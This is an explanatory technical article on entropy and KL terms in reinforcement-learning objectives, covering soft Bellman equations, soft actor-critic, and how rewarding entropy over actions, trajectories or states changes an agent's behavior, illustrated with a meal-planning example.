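# Entropy terms in reward maximization as a source of varied behavior

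## Why a reward maximizer settles on one action, and what entropy measures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual target is the total reward the agent can expect over time. Many methods add a second term to that target, the entropy of the agent's choices, which is a measure of how widely those choices spread over the available options. An agent that fully observes its situation can maximize reward alone by always making the same choice in the same situation, but with the entropy term, the best behavior is a mixture of choices. Designers use entropy terms in training robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models, and have given several reasons for doing so.

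### States, actions, policies and returns

A meal-planning program proposes a household's dinner every evening. The *state* is the situation in which the program chooses, here the contents of the refrigerator. The *actions* are the dishes it can propose: curry, soup or pasta. After dinner the household rates the meal from 0 to 10, and the rating is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. A policy is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1. For example, the program might propose curry whenever the refrigerator contains vegetables. A policy that proposes curry 60% of the time, soup 30% and pasta 10% is stochastic.

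Tonight's dinner also changes what the refrigerator holds tomorrow, so tonight's rating is not the whole worth of a dish. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*. To find how probable a trajectory is under a given policy, one multiplies the probability of the starting state by the policy's probability for each action along the way and by the environment's probability for each new state. The *return* is the total reward over the run, usually with a discount on later rewards:

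G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step.

The return from any single trajectory depends partly on chance, so the standard objective is the expected return, which is the average over all trajectories, weighted by probability. Murphy points out that maximizing it is an instance of maximum expected utility, the rule in decision theory that ranks gambles by their average worth. Researchers call the model a Markov decision process when the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

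### Why one best action is enough

Suppose that only tonight's meal matters and that, given what is in the refrigerator, the household's expected ratings are 8 for curry, 7 for soup and 5 for pasta. The 60/30/10 policy has an expected rating of 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.4. Moving ten percentage points of probability from pasta to curry adds 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3, whatever the rest of the mixture looks like. This is because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities. Each action contributes its probability times its expected reward, and spreading probability across actions adds nothing more. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so no mixture can beat 8, which the program gets by proposing curry every time.

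The argument survives when tomorrow comes back in. One replaces tonight's rating with the expected return from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return. The best attainable value v(s) of each state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

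v(s) = maxₐ E[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action may lead. The quantity inside the maximum is one number per action, a mixture of actions has the weighted average of those numbers, and so a single action always attains the maximum. Choosing such an action in every state gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from any starting point. No other policy does better, even one that randomizes or consults the entire history of the run.

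The linearity holds for a single decision when later behavior is fixed, but not for the policy as a whole, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. In an example from Grand-Clément, action 1 leads from the start to a left-hand state, where only action 1 reaches the goal, and action 2 leads to a right-hand state, where only action 2 does. An agent that always takes action 1 reaches the goal, and so does one that always takes action 2. Averaging these two optimal policies gives an agent that tosses a coin at each step and reaches the goal only half the time.

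The problem can also be written so that the objective is linear throughout. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The expected return is the sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) times the expected immediate reward for taking a in s, which is linear in μ. The attainable values of μ form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal, which is the same theorem.

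A reward maximizer can vary its actions without losing expected return only when several actions tie for the best. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain that a policy is optimal if, in each state, it puts probability only on actions that attain the maximum expected return. One of their examples is a grid with a special square from which all four moves earn +10 and lead to the same place. An agent gets the same expected return whether it always goes north from that square or picks a move at random. The objective allows variety there but doesn't reward it, so a program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will make the same move every time and lose no expected return.

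Even a very small difference in value between two actions is enough to rule out mixing them. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability p and the alternative leads there with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.5, every mixture of the two is optimal. At p = 0.51, the only optimal policy takes the better action every time, although choosing by coin toss would reach the rewarding state on 50% of attempts instead of 51%. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not make mixing optimal again, because neither changes which policies are optimal in this setting. Some designers will welcome a policy that doesn't randomize. Grand-Clément remarks that a randomized policy can be hard to justify to practitioners, for instance in health care, because part of the decision depends on a random-number generator.

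The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state. Murphy describes a robot whose camera shows a door. The same image could come from many places in a building, and each may call for a different action. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an agent choosing from its current observation alone has an optimal policy that is deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state, but it does not guarantee this for ambiguous observations. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine describe a cookie in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar may never find it. Choosing at random solves this problem, but so does memory, since an agent that remembers opening the left jar can try the right one next.

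A changing reward can also produce variety. If the household's ratings fall when curry is served night after night, a program whose state includes recent dinners will rotate the dishes simply because that earns higher ratings. The objective doesn't reward the spread of the probabilities itself in any of these cases. To do that, it needs a measure of spread.

### Entropy and the effective number of options

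The usual measure is Shannon entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. For a policy that takes action a with probability p(a) in some state, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions and an action of probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −ln p(a) is a measure of surprise, close to zero for an action that almost always occurs and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

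Entropy is zero only when one action has probability 1. Among n actions it is largest, at ln n, when all are equally likely. Moving probability between two actions raises entropy if it brings their probabilities closer together. The exponential of entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret than a value in nats. It gives the *effective number of options*, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same measure to count species when a few of them dominate a habitat.

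| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| One certain action | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 coin | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 2 |
| Dinner policy, 60/30/10 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
| Uniform choice among ten | 2.303 | 10 |

The 90/10 coin has an effective number of options below one and a half. Its rare side has a surprise of 2.30 nats but occurs only one time in ten, and the common side adds very little to the average. When choices are independent, their entropies add and their effective numbers multiply, so two fair coins have a total entropy of 2 × 0.693 = 1.386 nats and four equally likely results. When a later choice depends on an earlier one, the total is the entropy of the earlier choice plus the average entropy of the later one. This is convenient for an agent that acts in steps, because a designer can sum entropy along a run in the same way as reward.

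Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the options, not on what the options are. A uniform choice among ten nearly identical curries has an entropy of 2.303 nats, the same as a uniform choice among ten dishes, each from a different cuisine.

An entropy term adds the entropy of the agent's choices, multiplied by a weight α called the *temperature*, to the expected reward. Spreading probability across actions then raises the score, so the best policy becomes a mixture (a softmax, in which better actions get more probability). At α = 1, the 60/30/10 dinner policy scores 7.4 + 0.898 = 8.298, compared with 8 for proposing curry every night.

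### Objective, purpose and behavior

Three questions about an entropy term are easy to confuse: which policy scores highest under the objective as written, why the designer added the term, and what the agent does after training. The first can be answered mathematically. The second requires looking at the designer's stated reasons and at what the designer keeps when training is over. The third requires observing the agent, whose behavior can differ from the optimum because training only approximates it.

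Eysenbach and Levine note that a maximum-entropy objective, which counts the entropy of future choices along with the return, always has a stochastic policy as its solution, whereas the plain objective always has a deterministic solution. Yet many papers that train with the entropy term evaluate the corresponding deterministic policy. Eysenbach and Levine take this as a sign that those researchers should not be optimizing the stochastic policy. At the least, researchers who remove the randomness before testing probably did not want it in the final policy.

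Conversely, an agent can act at random with no entropy term in its objective, so varied behavior alone doesn't show that it was rewarded for variety. For example, ε-greedy, a common exploration method, takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. In Murphy's worked comparison, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time, no matter how much lower its estimated reward is. The agent's effective number of options is about 1.22.

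An entropy term can be interpreted as serving any of three purposes. The first is to help the agent explore and learn. The term keeps the agent trying actions whose value it does not yet know and smooths the optimization problem, so the agent finds a better policy than it otherwise would. The second is to protect against error, by producing a policy that still performs acceptably when the environment or the reward differs from the one in training. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) argues by proof for this robustness. The third is to encourage variety for its own sake, because the designer wants the agent to use many good behaviors and not just one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes close to this idea when it describes how several optimal deterministic policies could be combined into one stochastic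 policy that captures many modes of optimal behavior.

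## Writing an objective with an entropy term and solving it

A designer can put an entropy term into an objective in three ways. The first adds the entropy of the current choice to each policy update, the second adds the entropy of every choice in the run to the return, and the third penalizes the agent for departing from a given policy. The three have nearly the same solution for a single decision, but over a sequence of decisions they can lead the agent to different states.

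### Three forms of the term

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and H(s) is the entropy of the policy's choice there. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, estimate the return that follows each action and shift probability toward the actions with higher estimates. An *entropy bonus* also pushes each step toward higher entropy in the current state, but the estimated return still contains only rewards. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) tried an early version by adding an entropy-maximization strategy to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. They found that this variant did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

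The *maximum-entropy objective* makes entropy part of the return:

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ))].

The agent's best first action now depends partly on how much entropy it can have later. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, credit earlier work on such problems to Kappen (2005), Todorov (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008). Todorov worked in optimal control, and Ziebart's 2008 work was on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior.

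The *KL penalty* replaces entropy with a cost for departing from a *reference policy* π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure in each state:

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

The KL divergence D(s) of the policy from a reference policy is zero when the two agree in state s and positive otherwise. Control theorists call penalizing this divergence KL control, and they typically use the system's uncontrolled motion as the reference. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. When the reference is uniform over n actions, D(s) = ln n − H(s), where H(s) is the policy's entropy, so subtracting αD(s) is the same as adding αH(s) and subtracting the constant α ln n.

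| Form | What the agent maximizes | Does later entropy affect the present choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | In each state, expected return plus αH(s), with only rewards in the return | No |
| Maximum-entropy objective | E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ))] | Yes |
| KL penalty | E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − αD(sₜ))] | Yes, through later penalties, if the designer puts the penalty in the return |

The literature doesn't use these names consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes out the maximum-entropy objective and calls its extra term an entropy bonus. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) also uses "entropy bonus" for entropy that counts as future reward, and calls the one-step kind an "entropy cost". *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls the one-step kind "naive" and the other "proper".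 The formula for the policy update may not show which form an author means, because the two can share one policy loss and differ only in whether the value estimates include entropy (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020, *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*). To find out which objective a program optimizes, a reader should therefore check how it computes values.

### The best policy for a single choice

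For one decision, the KL form is the most general of the three, and a Lagrange multiplier solves it. The agent picks the probabilities π(a) to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) − α Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

where the probabilities must add up to 1. To handle that condition, add λ(1 − Σ π(a)) to J and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − α ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − α − λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/α) · exp(−1 − λ/α). The last factor is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities until they add up to 1. The optimum is

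π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(b) exp(r(b)/α).

If the reference is uniform, it cancels, leaving the softmax, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). The solution is unique because either kind of term makes the objective strongly concave in the probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) relies on this strong concavity for stable training.

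Schulman and colleagues reach the same result without a multiplier. They rearrange the objective into

J(π) = α ln Z − αD(π‖π*),

where the last term is the divergence of π from π*. Only that term depends on the policy, and it vanishes when π = π*. The formula also gives the exact loss from using any other policy.

In the dinner example, with ratings of 8 for curry, 7 for soup and 5 for pasta, the softmax at α = 1 assigns probabilities of 70.5% to curry, 25.9% to soup and 3.5% to pasta. Its expected rating is 7.635 and its entropy is 0.714 nats, so it scores 8.349. The 60/30/10 policy scored 8.298. The gap of 0.051 equals that policy's KL divergence from the softmax, as in the formula.

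| Temperature α | Curry | Soup | Pasta | Expected rating | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 10⁻¹³ | 8.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 7.635 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% | 6.818 | 2.98 |

The optimal program gives every dish a positive probability. Suppose a program proposes curry every night and then moves 0.1% of the probability to pasta. The expected rating falls by 0.003, but entropy rises by 0.0079 nats, so at α = 1 the move raises the score. At α = 0.1 the entropy gain adds only 0.00079, so the same move lowers the score, though a small enough move would still raise it. This is because the loss in expected rating is proportional to the size of the move, but the entropy gained per unit of probability grows without limit as the move gets smaller. A positive probability can still be too small to matter. At α = 0.1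 the optimal program proposes pasta about once in ten trillion dinners.

At the optimum, the reward of an action plus α times its surprise is the same for every action. For the three dishes at α = 1, the sums 8 + 0.349, 7 + 1.349 and 5 + 3.349 all equal 8.349. A worse dish has to be rarer, and therefore more surprising, to reach the same total. Because the totals are equal, moving probability from one dish to another can't improve the objective.

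The softmax depends only on the ratio r(a)/α, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature α. Rescaling the rewards therefore changes this agent's behavior, unlike that of a plain reward maximizer. This makes α harder to tune, because its value means little without the scale of the rewards.

With a reference that isn't uniform, the best policy can give a worse action more probability than a better one. Suppose the reference gives pasta a probability of 80% and the other two dishes 10% each. At α = 1 the optimum is 56.6% curry, 20.8% soup and 22.6% pasta, so pasta is more likely than soup although its rating is two points lower. If the reference gives a dish zero probability, giving it any probability makes the penalty infinite, so the optimum gives it zero too. The guarantee that every action keeps some probability therefore applies only to the reference's *support*,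 the actions to which it gives positive probability.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that, with a KL penalty, equally rewarded actions keep the ratio they had under the reference. The penalty therefore preserves variety that the reference already has, but it doesn't even out an uneven starting point. The paper also reports a small test with 100 actions in four equal blocks, two of them rewarded. A policy-gradient method with a KL penalty kept both rewarded blocks at every positive penalty weight.

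A designer who wants to keep the policy near a reference and also flatten it can use both terms. Juneja and colleagues do so in a game between two language models, one of which plants errors in mathematical reasoning while the other looks for them. If the KL weight is τ and the entropy weight is c, the same derivation gives a policy proportional to

π_ref(a)^(τ/(τ+c)) · exp(r(a)/(τ+c)).

The exponent on the reference is below 1, which pulls its probabilities closer together. With equal weights, two equally rewarded actions split 90/10 under the reference end up at 75/25.

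### Soft values for a sequence of choices

When choices follow one another, the one-step solution still applies in each state, with the immediate reward replaced by everything that follows the action. Let Q(s, a) be the best attainable sum of return and weighted entropy after taking a in s. It leaves out the entropy of the choice in s itself, which is the same whichever action the agent happens to draw. The *soft value* V(s) includes that entropy. In their 2017 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues show that the optimum satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

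Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/α].

The first equation is the ordinary one-step lookahead. The second is the *log-sum-exp*, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It comes from substituting the softmax into the objective, so it is the value of acting optimally when the objective includes entropy. The third is the softmax again, with V(s) scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

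With n actions, the soft value lies between the highest Q(s, a) and that value plus α ln n. It is close to the lower bound when one action is much better than the rest, and it equals the upper bound when all n actions have the same Q(s, a). As α falls to zero, the gap between the bounds disappears and the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum.

For a KL penalty, the sum has the reference probabilities inside it:

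V(s) = α ln Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

The KL version averages over the reference's actions, while the entropy version takes a plain sum. If nine actions are equally good, adding a tenth that is just as good raises the value of the entropy version by α ln(10/9) but leaves the KL version unchanged when its reference is uniform.

If the problem is small, an agent that knows the environment can solve these equations by starting with any guess for the soft values, computing every Q from the first equation, computing new soft values from the second, and repeating. A log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If γ is below 1, the guesses converge to the true values, and the third equation then gives the policy.

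Papers define Q differently. Liu and colleagues include the current state's entropy in Q, whereas Schulman and colleagues leave it out, as does "Soft Actor-Critic". Someone who combines a value formula from one convention with an update from the other may count the same entropy twice or not at all.

### A fork between one option and ten

A small example shows the difference between an agent that counts future entropy and one that doesn't. The agent chooses between two rooms. The left room has one action, with a reward of 1. The right room has ten actions, each with a reward of 0.8. Nothing else earns reward, there is no discount, and α = 0.1.

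A reward maximizer goes left every time. With the maximum-entropy objective, the left room has a soft value of 1, because a single action has no entropy. In the right room all ten actions tie, so the agent chooses among them uniformly, and the soft value is 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.03. The right room is now slightly better, and the softmax at the fork sends the agent there with probability

exp(10.3)/(exp(10) + exp(10.3)) ≈ 57.5%.

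With only an entropy bonus, the agent still chooses uniformly among the ten actions once it is in the right room. Its value estimate for that room is just 0.8, however, since the estimate contains no entropy. The softmax at the fork compares 0.8 with 1 and gives the right-hand room

exp(8)/(exp(10) + exp(8)) ≈ 12%.

The bonus at the fork makes the agent go right sometimes, and it would have the same effect if the right room had one action instead of ten. The maximum-entropy objective gives the agent credit for reaching a place with many options. At this temperature, the credit for ten equal options is 0.23, which exceeds the 0.2 loss in reward. The two amounts are equal at α = 0.087, and below that the maximum-entropy agent goes left more often than right.

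| Agent | Goes right | Expected reward | Entropy of the whole run (nats) | Expected reward + α × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Entropy bonus | 11.9% | 0.976 | 0.640 | 1.040 |
| Maximum-entropy objective | 57.5% | 0.885 | 2.006 | 1.086 |

The maximum-entropy agent gives up about 11% of the attainable reward, and its effective number of different runs is about 7.4. This is a good trade if the designer is willing to accept less reward for a repertoire of ten workable actions. If the entropy term was included only to keep the agent exploring during training, the preference for the right-hand room is a distortion.

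Weighting whole trajectories gives the same answer. The fork allows eleven trajectories, one worth 1 and ten worth 0.8. If each gets a probability proportional to exp(return/α), the one through the left room has weight exp(10) and the ten on the right have a combined weight of 10 × exp(8), so the right-hand share is again 57.5%. This weighting applies when, as here, actions have deterministic results and there is no discount. More generally, Haarnoja and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that the maximum-entropy objective promotes entropy over the entire trajectory, while methods that raise entropy only at the current step don't steer the policy toward states where it will have high entropy later.

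With a KL penalty and a uniform reference in every state, the agent also goes right 12% of the time, even when future penalties count. A uniform choice in the right room matches the reference and incurs no penalty, so that room is worth 0.8. The entropy and KL forms differ by α ln n in each state, and the difference isn't constant because n is 1 in one room and 10 in the other. Reproducing the maximum-entropy result with a KL penalty would require a reference that goes right ten times out of eleven, so that all eleven trajectories are equally likely under it.

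### Soft actor-critic

A robot's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so a program can't compute soft values by listing every state and action. The policy is a probability density over actions, and the sum in the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that the program generally can't evaluate exactly. The *soft actor-critic* (SAC) algorithm uses sampling instead. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe its aim as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible.

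The "actor" is a neural network that represents the policy, and the "critic" is a network that estimates Q. The design starts from an exact procedure called soft policy iteration, which alternates between two operations. The first evaluates the current policy, using

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)],

where the average is over actions drawn from that policy. This needs only samples, not an integral over all actions. The second operation moves the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the softmax of the new Q-values. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, prove for a finite number of actions that alternating the two never lowers the soft value and converges to the best policy in the class that the designer allows.

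SAC replaces both exact operations with small updates to neural networks. One round of the version in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* goes as follows.

1. The agent draws an action from its current policy, carries it out, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory called a replay pool.
2. The program takes a batch of stored experiences. For each one it draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy in the next state s′ and computes a target, y = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)].
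3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.
4. It adjusts the actor to increase the average of Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s), which is the expected Q-value plus weighted entropy in the states of the batch.
5. It raises or lowers α to bring the policy's average entropy toward a chosen target.
6. It moves a second, slower copy of the critic a little toward the current one. The targets in step 2 use this slower copy, which makes training more stable.

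Suppose that in step 2 the actions are discrete, r = 1, γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and Q(s′, a′) = 5, and that the policy chooses a′ with probability 0.2. The surprise of a′ is 1.609, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × (5 + 0.161) = 6.109. Without the entropy term it would be 5.95. Over many updates, this difference propagates to the critic's estimates for earlier states, so the agent learns that a state with room for variety lies ahead. Deleting the entropy term from step 2 but keeping it in step 4 turns SAC into a method with only an entropy bonus. At the fork, this would reduce the agent's probability of going right from 57.5% to 12%.

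The algorithm trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, it tends to choose ones that a critic has overestimated, and two independently trained critics are less likely to overestimate the same action. Haarnoja and colleagues report that one critic was enough to learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but that two made training much faster. In step 4, the actor computes its action from the state and a random number, so the program can compute how a small change in the actor's network would change the action and its Q-value.

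SAC can reuse old experience, so it needs fewer new trials than methods that discard their data after each update. Haarnoja and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world time.

SAC's policy is usually a Gaussian, which has a single peak and is often much simpler than the ideal softmax. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the softmax of the true Q-values has two peaks, and a Gaussian that covers both also puts probability on the actions between them, which cause a collision. The convergence proof guarantees only the best policy within the allowed class, which may not take both routes. The 2017 paper addressed this by training a separate network to draw samples from the softmax. The SAC results on the simulated benchmarks come from executing the mean action instead of a random draw, so those scores don't measure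 how varied the trained agent's behavior would be.

### When entropy pays an agent to keep going

At the fork, the agent chooses between two rooms, but an agent also chooses between continuing an episode and ending it. The objective adds entropy at every step until the episode ends. If that entropy is positive, a maximum-entropy agent has a reason unrelated to the task to prolong the episode.

Yu and colleagues built a chain of five positions to show this effect. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 for every step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only actions of at least 0.8 move it right. A uniform choice over that range has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. At α = 0.2, this entropy adds 0.14 per step, which turns the loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.09. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress toward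 the end of the chain. With an adjustable α, it eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more experience than a variant that kept entropy in the policy update and removed it from the value estimates.

The entropy term can also have the opposite effect and lead an agent to end an episode early, even when it would earn more reward by continuing. The entropy of a continuous choice is negative when the density concentrates on a narrow range. For example, a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.5 has an entropy of −0.69 nats. When the entropy is negative, the term subtracts from the agent's objective at every step, so a longer episode may score lower than a shorter one.

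The same team found a less artificial case in a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points for falling. After about a million steps of training with SAC, the robot had learned to do the splits. It stayed on the ground without falling or moving forward until the time limit, earning an entropy bonus at each step. The bonus faded at about 1.2 million steps as the algorithm lowered α, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million. The entropy term can therefore still affect behavior when the final temperature is small, because the agent may keep a habit it learned while the temperature was high.

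Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first removes entropy from the value estimates, as in the variant on the chain. The second keeps it but subtracts its running average, so the entropy term is close to zero except in states with unusually high or low entropy. Both variants solved the chain. On the harder version of the walking task, which adds obstacles, pits and stairs, removing entropy from the value estimates worked better than subtracting its average.

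The constant that separates an entropy term from a KL penalty matters for the same reason. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared two versions of soft Q-learning, a method that learns soft values directly. One used entropy and the other a KL penalty against a uniform policy, so they differed only by a constant at each step. The entropy version did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning and the KL version did worse, although each game had only two runs. They suggest that the entropy version's advantage may have come from the added constant, which encourages longer episodes, rather than from the randomness of its choices.

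## Choosing what the entropy is taken over

The objectives described so far reward entropy in the agent's actions. A designer can instead reward entropy in whole trajectories, in the states the agent visits, or in classes of outcome. An agent that maximizes one of these entropies can score low on another, so the designer has to choose which kind of variety is worth having before deciding how much reward to give up for it.

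### One fork, four kinds of entropy

In a variant of the earlier fork, the left room still has one action and the right room ten, but there are no rewards and each of the eleven actions leads out through its own exit. Every run passes through three states: the fork, a room and an exit. The table shows how often an agent that maximizes only entropy chooses the right room.

| Entropy over | Formula | Goes right |
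|---|---|---|
| Actions, in each state separately | −Σ π(a) ln π(a) | 50% |
| Trajectories τ | −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) | 90.9% |
| Visited states | −Σ d(s) ln d(s) | 76.0% |
| Classes of outcome c (here, the two rooms) | −Σ P(c) ln P(c) | 50% |

The fork offers two actions, so maximizing entropy there alone gives an even split. Ten of the eleven trajectories go right, so an agent that makes all trajectories equally likely goes right ten times out of eleven. In the third row, d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, averaged over runs. Going right spreads the agent's visits over ten exits, but visiting the two rooms equally requires an even split, so the entropy of d(s) is highest when the agent goes right 76% of the time. If all eleven actions led to the same exit, the agent would go right only 50% of the time, while an agent that makes all action sequences equally likely would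 still go right ten times out of eleven. With the two rooms as classes, the agent visits each room half the time and loses nothing by always using the same exit from the right room.

The maximum-entropy objective adds up action entropy over the run, which here equals the trajectory entropy because each action has only one possible result. If results are random, the trajectory entropy is larger. It is the sum of the entropy of the starting state, the expected entropy of the agent's choices, and the expected entropy of the environment's responses. An agent that maximizes this total can therefore raise its score by playing a slot machine, since the results are hard to predict. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes a 2025 objective that weights the entropy of choices and responses separately, so a designer can reduce the credit for noise. *Complex behavior from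 intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) makes trajectory entropy an agent's whole goal.

Maximizing the variety of a walker's paths can make it spread its time less evenly across positions. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) compares two walkers on a network. One moves to each neighboring point with equal probability. The other makes all paths of a given length between the same endpoints equally probable, which maximizes the entropy of the path. In a corridor of five positions, the step-by-step walker spends 25% of its time in the middle and 12.5% at each end. The path-maximizing walker spends 33.3% in the middle and 8.3% at each end, because fewer paths pass through an end position, which allows only one next move. Its effective number of positions is 4.36, compared with 4.76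 for the step-by-step walker.

The effect is much stronger on large, irregular networks. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) shows that the path-maximizing walker concentrates in the largest nearly spherical region without defects, such as missing connections. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) also describes strong localization on networks that are only slightly disordered. High trajectory entropy therefore does not guarantee that a robot will cover a building.

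### Spreading visits over states

The natural objective for coverage is the entropy of d, the distribution of the agent's visits across states. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) study an agent that has no reward and tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. They define d with a discount, so earlier visits count for more.

Unlike expected return, entropy is a curved function of the visit counts. Its maximum can lie inside the polytope of attainable counts, away from the corners that correspond to deterministic policies, so the agent may have to randomize. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues reaches such a point by combining policies that each maximize an ordinary reward:

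1. It estimates how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. It gives each state a reward close to its surprise, −ln d(s). A state that takes up 1% of the agent's time earns 4.61 and one that takes up 50% earns 0.69.
3. It finds a policy that approximately maximizes this reward.
4. It adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight, reduces the other weights in proportion, and repeats.

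Hazan and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the mixture comes as close as desired to the maximum entropy. Their guarantee is loose, requiring about 25 million rounds to get within 0.1 nats of the maximum for 100 states. In what they describe as preliminary experiments, the agent reached the accessible states within a small number of rounds.

Hazan and colleagues also had to decide what to count as a state in their experiments. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, they reduced 29 measurements to seven numbers, including the robot's position on the ground, and divided each into 15 or 16 bins, which makes about 194 million cells. With other bins, the same movements would have a different entropy. The method also lets a designer choose a target distribution over states and penalize the KL divergence from it, which is useful when some states matter more than others. Without such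 a target, a meal-planning program that maximized state entropy would choose meals that led to as many different refrigerator contents as possible, whether or not the household liked the dinners.

### Duplicate options

Suppose a program with an entropy term chooses between a hike and a film that are equally good. It chooses each half the time. If someone lists the film ten times, once for each of ten equivalent seats, the program has eleven equally good options and gives each a probability of 1/11. The hike's probability falls from 50% to 9.1%, even though neither the hike nor the film has changed.

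Economists know this problem from models of consumer choice. In R. Duncan Luce's model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its weight. The softmax is a Luce model with weights exp(r/α). *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) recounts Gérard Debreu's 1960 example of a commuter who takes a train or a red bus with equal probability, until a blue bus also becomes available. In Luce's model, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available, so the train and the red bus stay equally likely and each of the three options gets one third. A real commuter would plausibly still take the train half the time and divide the rest between the buses. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) calls Luce's model unrealistic because it assumes too much substitutability between options.

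The size of the error is easy to calculate. If an option with reward r appears k times, its copies have a combined weight of

k · exp(r/α) = exp((r + α ln k)/α),

so listing it k times has the same effect on its total probability as raising its reward by α ln k. In the dinner example at α = 1, suppose the program lists pasta in ten shapes, each with the same rating of 5. The ten shapes act like one dish with a rating of 7.30, which is higher than soup's 7. Pasta's share rises from 3.5% to 26.7%, while curry falls from 70.5% to 53.6%.

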